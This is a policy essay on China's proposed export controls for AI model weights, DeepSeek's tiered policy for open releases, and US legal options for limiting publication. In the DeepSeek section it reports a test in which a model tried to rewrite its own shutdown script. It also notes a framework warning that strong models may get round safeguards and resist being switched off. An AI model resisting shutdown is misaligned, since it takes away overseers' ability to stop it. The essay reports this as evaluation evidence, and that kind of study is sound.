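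No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold but twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Four had more than two trillion weights, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test could cover the most models because its measures include training efficiency and the number of requests a model receives, so a small, efficiently trained and popular model might need a licence.

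Press accounts disagree about whether the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the tests as applying to such models, while Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) treats important data as a separate reason for control. If the Straits Times is right, a model trained only on ordinary web text might escape the controls.

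The Commerce Ministry answered reporters' questions about foreign access. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the answers, which treat a restricted model differently depending on how it reaches people abroad:

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Uses it through a website, an app or an API (an interface for other programs) | Outside the controls |
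| Runs a lightweight version on a phone or similar device | Outside the controls |
| Downloads weights that were already public | Outside the controls |
| Downloads weights that the developer is newly publishing | Automatic licence |
| Uses a copy that the Chinese company runs on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |
| Has the Chinese company install it on local servers | Licence needed |

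Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to run a model with 2.4 trillion weights on its own machines. Under the proposal, if the developer publishes the weights, an automatic licence covers the release and the bank can download them. If the developer keeps the weights private and sends engineers to install the model, it has to apply for an ordinary licence. Publishing the weights is therefore easier than installing the model privately, even though publication can't be undone. President Biden's export rule of January 2025 had the same odd result because it exempted published weights. This approach makes much more sense for protecting trade secrets and encouraging openness than for stopping dangerous models from spreading.

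The treatment of hacking ability is less clear. A ban on technology for generating malicious code could cover only specialised attack tools, or also general models that are very good at writing such code. An automatic licence for open releases might not help a developer whose model fell under the ban.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until they issue the final catalogue, companies must register before exporting anything on the list. ChinaTalk found no such interim requirement in earlier revisions and suggests the government is collecting data before deciding what to license. In October a social media account of the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing (IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*).

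The early practice was therefore permissive. But registration gives officials notice of each release, and they could later replace automatic licences with slower ones. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as showing that Beijing can stop the flow of models when it wants to. ChinaTalk also expects some developers to rush out large models before the rules become final, because the rules won't cover models that are already public. Others could keep their models just under two trillion weights. That will be hard for Alibaba, which announced in September that it plans models with five to ten trillion.

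### The standards body's framework

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 14 September 2026. According to Actualno, it was the first version to warn that the most powerful models may get round their safeguards and resist being switched off.

According to Tse and colleagues, the committee advises developers of open models to agree with the communities that share and adapt their work on rules for disclosing risks, to state which uses they prohibit, and to tell people who download a model what security duties come with it. Developers face no penalty for ignoring this guidance. It would help a hospital that wants to use a model responsibly, but do little to stop someone who ignores the prohibited uses. It also leaves open when a developer should keep its weights private, a question DeepSeek itself addressed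 in December.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) sets out the rules in detail.

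The company will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves. In each area, it will compare the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. The result is one of three levels.

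| Level | Position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or stronger than the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, testing without filters, approval by the ethics committee, and consideration of a phased release |
| L3 | Equal to or stronger than the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that documents a sufficient margin of safety |

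A red line is an outcome the developer considers unacceptable. DeepSeek refers to the red lines in an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and says such limits rest mainly on expert judgement. The margin of safety is the distance between what the model can do and the nearest red line, after allowing for measures that reduce the risk. If DeepSeek can't show a large enough margin for an L3 model, it can postpone the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

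DeepSeek approves hosting and downloads separately, so it may offer a model on its website but never release it for download. The filters on its servers aren't included with the weights, so before publishing a model, DeepSeek will switch them off and test the model again in all four areas. ChinaTechNews describes this test as a condition of every open release, but IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* mentions it only for L2.

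A Concordia AI result published about a week earlier shows why the test matters. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted version would have given the lower figure.

### Three invented models

The scores below are hypothetical, and higher scores mean more dangerous abilities. Real cases will be less clear-cut, because DeepSeek has not published fixed numerical limits and would rely on experts to make the comparison.

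| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Chemical and biological | 45 | 70 | 35 | 40 | 72 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 65 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Average | 46 | 73 | 36 | 44 | 44 |
| **Level** | | | **L1** | **L2** | **L3** |

Model A is weaker than the strongest open model in every area, so DeepSeek can host it and publish it under standard procedures.

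Model B is better at cyberattacks than the strongest open model but worse than the closed models. Before releasing the model, DeepSeek has to check it against the red lines, reduce the risk, test it without filters and get the committee's approval. DeepSeek might give security companies the weights a month before the public.

Model C specialises in chemistry and biology. Its average score is below that of the strongest open model, so a general ranking would not single it out, but its score of 72 in one area makes it L3. DeepSeek could still offer it online with filters. To publish the weights, DeepSeek would have to show, for example, that the model fails at several essential steps in making a known pathogen and that users could not easily fix those failures. Without such evidence, DeepSeek might retrain the model on less biology data and assess the new version.

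Six months later, another company publishes a model that scores 65 on cyberattacks. Model B, unchanged, would now be L1, and DeepSeek could publish a model just like it without the extra checks for L2. DeepSeek's definition of L1 therefore allows small increases in risk to add up over successive releases. Conversely, if other companies stop publishing strong models, the baseline for comparison stays the same and more of DeepSeek's new models become L2.

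The top level, L3, has a similar weakness. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 three to six months behind the best closed models. As long as a gap like that persists in every risk area, none of DeepSeek's models will be L3, however dangerous they become, because the closed models keep improving too. The scheme would then depend mostly on the red-line analysis at L2, the only part based on how dangerous a model is instead of how it ranks.

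### How other Chinese developers approach release

In November, a few weeks before DeepSeek's policy, Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for open-weight models. It sorts models by the risk that remains after safeguards. Developers can fully release green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. DeepSeek says the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it (Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026)). Tse and colleagues had made the same point in very similar words.

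The two documents differ on what to test, and Tse and colleagues take the stricter approach. Switching off DeepSeek's online filters does not remove the refusals trained into the model's weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to fine-tune those away too when they test a model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to judge an open model by the most a well-funded user could get it to do. They therefore argue that a given ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one.

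They also want developers to consider how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not in one that doesn't. The idea is sound but hard to apply to published weights, which reach every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least protected country.

DeepSeek covers loss of control, while Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia's own shutdown test gives some reason to reconsider, since the DeepSeek model misbehaved more often without the provider's filters.

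Alibaba and Tencent have instead released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, Actualno reports. They did so while the ministries were consulting on the ban, as Ding and Anderson reported. Reducing this ability lets a company still publish the model, but it also makes the model less useful to defenders, and fine-tuning may restore the ability.

### Who checks the developers

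DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members and may include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. The company will review its AI risk management policy at least once a year, and it requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases. These arrangements are sensible, but the company runs all of them. Future model cards will state which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish the model. However, DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so readers will have to trust much of its reasoning.

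The industry's record gives some cause for doubt. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September 2025 a source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek tested for severe risks internally, but the company published no results (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, 2025). It also published no safety tests when it released V3.2 that December (Transformer, *The problem with DeepSeek*). The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno.

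China's export and chatbot checks focus on matters other than severe risks. On the export registration form, exporters state who will receive a technology, how the recipient will use it and how secret it is. Officials could use the answers to spot a sale to a foreign army, but not to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The approval system for chatbots mainly covers content. If a Chinese agency tests open weights for severe risks before release, it has not published the results.

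Most of the public evidence so far has come from outsiders. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, and Concordia tests Chinese models from within China. Concordia is independent of DeepSeek, though it wrote its framework with Z.AI, one of DeepSeek's main competitors. Anyone can repeat the tests once the weights are published, but it is then too late to stop the release.

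### What a closing would mean for other countries

These decisions matter particularly to companies and governments outside the United States and China, because downloaded Chinese weights are an affordable protection against losing access to a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* said that DeepSeek's low cost and ease of deployment had made it popular in developing countries. Shivam lists DeepSeek and Qwen among the models that Indian businesses use, and says the proposed controls leave those businesses unsure about future releases, local installation and commercial use.

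If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, users would keep the ones they already had, so they would feel the effects gradually. A ministry that runs a tax helpline on V4 could carry on for years, while a company that sells coding tools would notice the lack of new models within months.

They could replace the Chinese models with Meta's Muse Spark Open or OpenAI's gpt-oss, which are available to download, but Meta has already withdrawn from open release once. Apertus, which comes from public institutions, is another option but is much weaker. They could also rent access to the newest Chinese models, since the proposed controls don't cover hosted services, but they would then depend on a Chinese supplier much as other customers depend on American ones.

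China could also restrict access to its models only partly. The Commerce Ministry promised easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation when they need technology for training, sharing or joint rule-making. Access to the best models might then depend on diplomatic ties, much as access to American chips has.

The poorest users might be the last to feel a move away from open models. A clinic or small university is more likely to run a model with a few billion weights, which will seldom meet the ministries' thresholds and which DeepSeek would usually classify as L1. But many small models are distilled from large ones. If the large ones were offered only as hosted services, a university in Nairobi that wanted a better Swahili model could no longer run a strong teacher model on its own machines, and would need the owner's permission to train on the model's outputs.

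## Who should decide what is published, and could a limit be enforced?

In most countries the developer of a model decides whether to publish its weights. DeepSeek has assigned that decision to an ethics committee, and Meta's executives decided for Muse Spark. An independent evaluator, a national government or an international body could decide instead. Whoever decides would need a way to enforce a refusal, which is hard because a single copy of the weights is enough to defeat it.

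### Four possible decision-makers

| | Knowledge of the model | Incentives | Accountability to the public | Danger of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, since it has the training data and every version | Publishing brings attention and users; withholding protects sales | Weak | Presenting a commercial choice as a safety decision |
| Independent evaluator | Good if the developer grants access | Depends on who pays, and on keeping developers' cooperation | Indirect, through a public funder | Low while it only reports its findings |
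| National government | Secret intelligence about attackers, but few specialists | Security, mixed with industrial policy and politics | Elections and courts, if the decision is public | High: it could favour some firms and punish others |
| International body | Depends on what its members share | Rivalry among members | Remote | Strong members could use it against competitors |

Developers know their models best, but they also have a financial interest in what is published. In *Beyond the Binary*, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, point out that Meta published Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They also compare two decisions from spring 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons, and put extra protections around it. DeepSeek published an update of R1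 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, with minimal constraints. General benchmarks don't measure biological risk, so R1 may have been the safer of the two, but nobody was required to check.

An evaluator with no commercial interest can judge more fairly, provided the developer cooperates. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing an outside evaluator inside each laboratory, with the same access to the training process as an employee. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed particular dangerous abilities. The evaluator would see much more than AISI and CAISI saw when they tested Kimi K3 shortly before its release. No outside evaluator has a continuing role in a Chinese laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, though Chinese regulators can inspect the training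 data and algorithms behind public chatbots.

Evaluators can measure what a model does, but they have no special standing to make the political judgement of how much risk the public should accept in return for cheaper AI. A government has the authority to make that judgement, and in a democracy voters can punish its mistakes. But governments are short of specialists. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began.

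Published weights spread across borders, so an international body would suit the problem best. The Centre's researchers point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Scientific Advisory Board regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the chemical weapons treaty. AI has no such treaty, and President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

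It would make sense to divide the work. Evaluators would report what a model can do without its safeguards, a government would apply a limit that legislators had set in public, and a court could overrule the government. The existing proposals include parts of this arrangement.

### Matching openness to tested danger

The Centre's researchers would allow more openness the more convincingly a developer shows that a model is safe. Most models would stay fully open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but is useful to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. The researchers accept that some future models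 may be too dangerous for any of these channels.

This scheme fits the evidence that danger varies greatly between models. Its weakest part is the restricted download, because a single recipient can make the model public, as happened when Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers. The sandbox is safer, but researchers who use it lose much of the independence that makes weights valuable to them. The scheme also depends on developers' goodwill until a government makes it compulsory.

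Amodei would make the testing compulsory. In his July statement for Anthropic, he says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the models are published, since the most dangerous ones might go straight to an army. His second fear is misuse and loss of control, which open weights may make worse.

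To counter the first danger, he wants the US government to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter large-scale distillation. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them. To counter the second, he wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released.

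Testing every capable model by the same standard is fairer than exempting open ones, as the White House's August framework reportedly does. However, the statement does not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. The plan's chip controls also work against its testing proposal. Amodei says testing must include China to be effective, but Beijing objects to measures that would stop it catching up, which is what the chip controls are meant to do. He hopes for limited cooperation on biological weapons because a pandemic would hurt China too.

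### Access to the American market

MacCarthy would require any model to pass safety tests before it is sold in the United States, and says the government should ban any that fail.

The usual objection to a ban is that law-abiding companies would obey it and criminals would download the model abroad. Amodei similarly argues that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws, and that a ban would push dangerous models into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, which most people never visit.

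His reply is more convincing for some harms than for others. If a ban kept a hacking model from nine out of ten criminals, there would probably be far fewer attacks, and the ban would be worthwhile. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, one person who evaded the ban might be enough to cause the disaster. An imperfect ban is therefore least effective against the danger that most justifies it, although it would still reduce the number of people who might try.

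The threat of losing market access also influences only developers who want to sell in that market. Moonshot earns money from hosted access and from agreements with large hosts, so it has more to lose than a developer that wants prestige or whose government pays for the work. Officials could also misuse a safety test to protect American sellers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) already describes the more plausible case against open weights as a trade argument, so a test that Chinese models kept failing would need published methods to be credible.

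### Paying for safer open models

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, addresses the shortage of good American open models. The leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The institute proposes that Congress grant this protection if the developers commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

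For the first time, users would have a reason to expect the next release. Meta's changes of policy show why that matters. The institute admits that the acceptable range is narrow, since a model would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the developer's best work. If Chinese models improve quickly, there may be no model that meets all three conditions. A schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, who would delay a promised release each time they failed a model. The arrangement would bind only the companies that wanted antitrust protection.

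Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests a simpler way to get the same models. The government would commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. This would cost taxpayers far more than antitrust protection but wouldn't require rival companies to work more closely together. Neither plan would stop anyone else from publishing a dangerous model.

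### Why export law does not cover published weights

A ban like the one MacCarthy proposes would need new legislation, because export controls, the government's quickest existing tool, do not apply to published material. American export rules govern items that leave the country and "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States passes controlled technology to a foreigner. Section 734.7 of the rules exempts software and technology that anyone can obtain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exemption reflects the constitutional value of free access to information. It also has a practical basis, since an export licence controls who receives something and anyone can download a public file.

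If the government placed export controls on a model, its developer might need a licence to show the weights to a foreign engineer in its own office, but the rules would not cover the same weights on a public website. It is unclear whether the government could order the developer in advance not to upload them, and no court has ruled on this for model weights.

The Commerce Department took the opposite approach in June 2026, when it restricted access to two closed Anthropic models. It relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military intelligence users. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel the claim that access to a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on that claim because a customer who sends Claude a question never sees the weights or the code. The department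 has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Lawyers for one customer made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June.

Export law is well suited to controlling transfers of secret weights, but it is doubtful whether it suits hosted access. It does not cover published weights, which nobody can recall.

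Officials could narrow the exemption, since it is in the department's own regulations. They did so in 2020 for files used to 3D-print guns, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Sanctions law is harder to adapt because Congress has barred the president from using it against "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether a model counts. Writers in Just Security expect export controls on open models to be porous in any case, and favour deciding how to release each model according to its risk.

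### Are weights speech?

A developer would probably challenge a publication ban in court as a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence for both. He sued, and a panel of appeal judges ruled in his favour, holding that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its export rules and the rehearing never took place.

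The opinion has no legal force, but other courts adopted its reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), judges agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was directed at what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are unlike source code because people can't read them. A programmer can follow a few lines of code, but even an expert has to run a model, or analyse its billions of weights with special tools, to learn what it does. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which a new padlock is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain it.

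He allows some exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game, though most users can exercise that right through hosted access. Someone who publishes weights to protest against AI regulation is also expressing an opinion, but the government could still stop them for an important reason unrelated to suppressing that opinion.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) agrees that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Bartholdi (2026) bases his case on a model's answers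 instead of its weights. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file. Bartholdi's argument is harder to dismiss, because banning a model also stops people from reading what it writes. The outcome would depend heavily on the government's reason for refusing publication. A refusal based on tests showing that a model can guide a beginner through making a virus would have a good chance of surviving even strict scrutiny. The Manhattan Institute also lists the repetition of official propaganda among the risks of Chinese models, but banning a model for that reason would be ordinary censorship.

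Writers who disagreed about the merits of California's SB 1047 agreed in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that the free-speech objection to it was weak. But that bill relied on a duty of care, and courts are more suspicious of systems that require permission in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections, even though the First Amendment status of weights is unclear. American law has a model for these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court held that a film censor must prove its case, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge.

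### Following one dangerous model

Suppose an American company finishes a model the size of Kimi K3. Testers find that, with its refusals removed, it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and the company wants to publish it anyway.

As long as every copy is on the developer's machines, a single order could stop the release, but no American law clearly authorises one. California's SB 53 would make the company publish information about the danger. The Commerce Department could send a letter like the one it sent in June, which the company could challenge. If the company offered the model in the EU, the European Commission could order it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model there. An employee could get around any of these measures by leaking the model. A developer in Hangzhou would be outside American law, and China's export controls on models of this size are still a draft.

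The company then uploads the weights to Hugging Face. Hugging Face is an American business, so Congress could require it to remove a banned model, but for now removal depends mostly on the site's own rules. Even an order issued the next morning would come too late to stop a well-prepared group, because a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can download a model of K3's size in three and a half hours. Anyone who had a copy could also upload an altered version under another name.

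Cloud companies are the next point of control. A ban could reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as MacCarthy says, and they would quickly stop selling access to the model. They would find it harder to notice a customer who rents plain servers and loads the weights privately, because they don't normally inspect what customers run. They could look for known files, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so the files would no longer match.

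A model running on a private server is very hard to detect. Police can search the building if they have evidence of a crime, and making a biological weapon is a crime whatever tools someone uses. Congress could also ban possession of the weights, as it has with child abuse images. The size of a model like K3 gives some protection, because the machines needed to run it cost far more than most criminals can spend, but a smaller model distilled from it might run on a laptop.

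The last copy of a restricted file sits on a server in a country with no such restriction, or on a file-sharing network that nobody operates. American courts can order domestic internet providers and search engines to block a foreign site, but people can get around the blocks, and only the government of the country hosting the server can remove the file.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. In this example, the best chokepoint is before the model is uploaded. Controls at Hugging Face and the cloud companies would mostly keep the model from businesses and casual users. A hospital would comply, but hackers who were already breaking the law might not. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model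 against organisations in 14 countries.

### What the United States and China have discussed

The strongest open models are Chinese, so a limit that took effect before upload would need Beijing's help. The two governments first held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed them again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a planned protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, such a protocol would rule out publishing the weights of any model it covered. Neither government has publicly said this, and two months later Xi Jinping urged China to encourage open source.

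Later talks moved towards accidents, and on 20 September Bessent proposed that the US and China warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes an analyst who thought they might take up distillation and AI weapons later, once they trusted each other more. American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation campaigns less than two weeks earlier.

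During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", while China calls it a dialogue on "AI". On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing.

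EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the U.S.-China channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The two leaders promised more cooperation but announced no breakthrough. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed.

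Public accounts of the dialogue mention no limits on open weights. An exchange of testing methods could lead to such limits, because two governments that measured danger in the same way could at least agree on which models worried them. MacCarthy thinks narrow, technical cooperation can survive wider rivalry, and notes that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. Hedlin thinks Beijing would trust American proposals more if the United States had strong open models that the same limits would restrict. He also suggests that Washington share techniques for making open models safer, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

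### Is a licensing power too dangerous?

Anyone with the power to stop a dangerous release could also stop one that was merely unwelcome. A national licensing office would hold more power over AI than any single company does, and open models exist partly to prevent that kind of control. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is currently a greater risk than the security problems of open models, because it could let officials interfere with access to information and services.

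The events of June 2026 support this worry. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the same weakness affected models already on the market for months. Two weeks later the government allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, so officials were choosing which companies could use one of the world's most capable models. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. A government that blocks a release may also keep the model for its own use.

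Supporters of licensing can reply that without it the public has no say in what is published, because the developer, who may be in another country, makes that decision permanently.

The reply is right about the few models that could help people cause mass deaths, but it does not justify licensing ordinary ones. A law could reflect that difference by stating the dangerous abilities in advance, applying the same tests to every developer, and allowing publication by default if officials missed a deadline. The deadline is important because models lose their commercial value within months, so a year's wrongful delay would be nearly as bad for a developer as a permanent ban. Officials would have to give reasons that a court could review, and the law would expire unless legislators renewed it. People could still use the models already in circulation, which no licensing office could withdraw.

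Critics can answer that officials find ways round legal limits. Export law already defined an export before June 2026, and the Commerce Department stretched the definition to cover a chatbot. But it did so when Congress had passed no licensing law for AI models, so the lack of such a law did not protect Anthropic's customers. A narrow statute would at least give courts a clear rule to enforce against the government.
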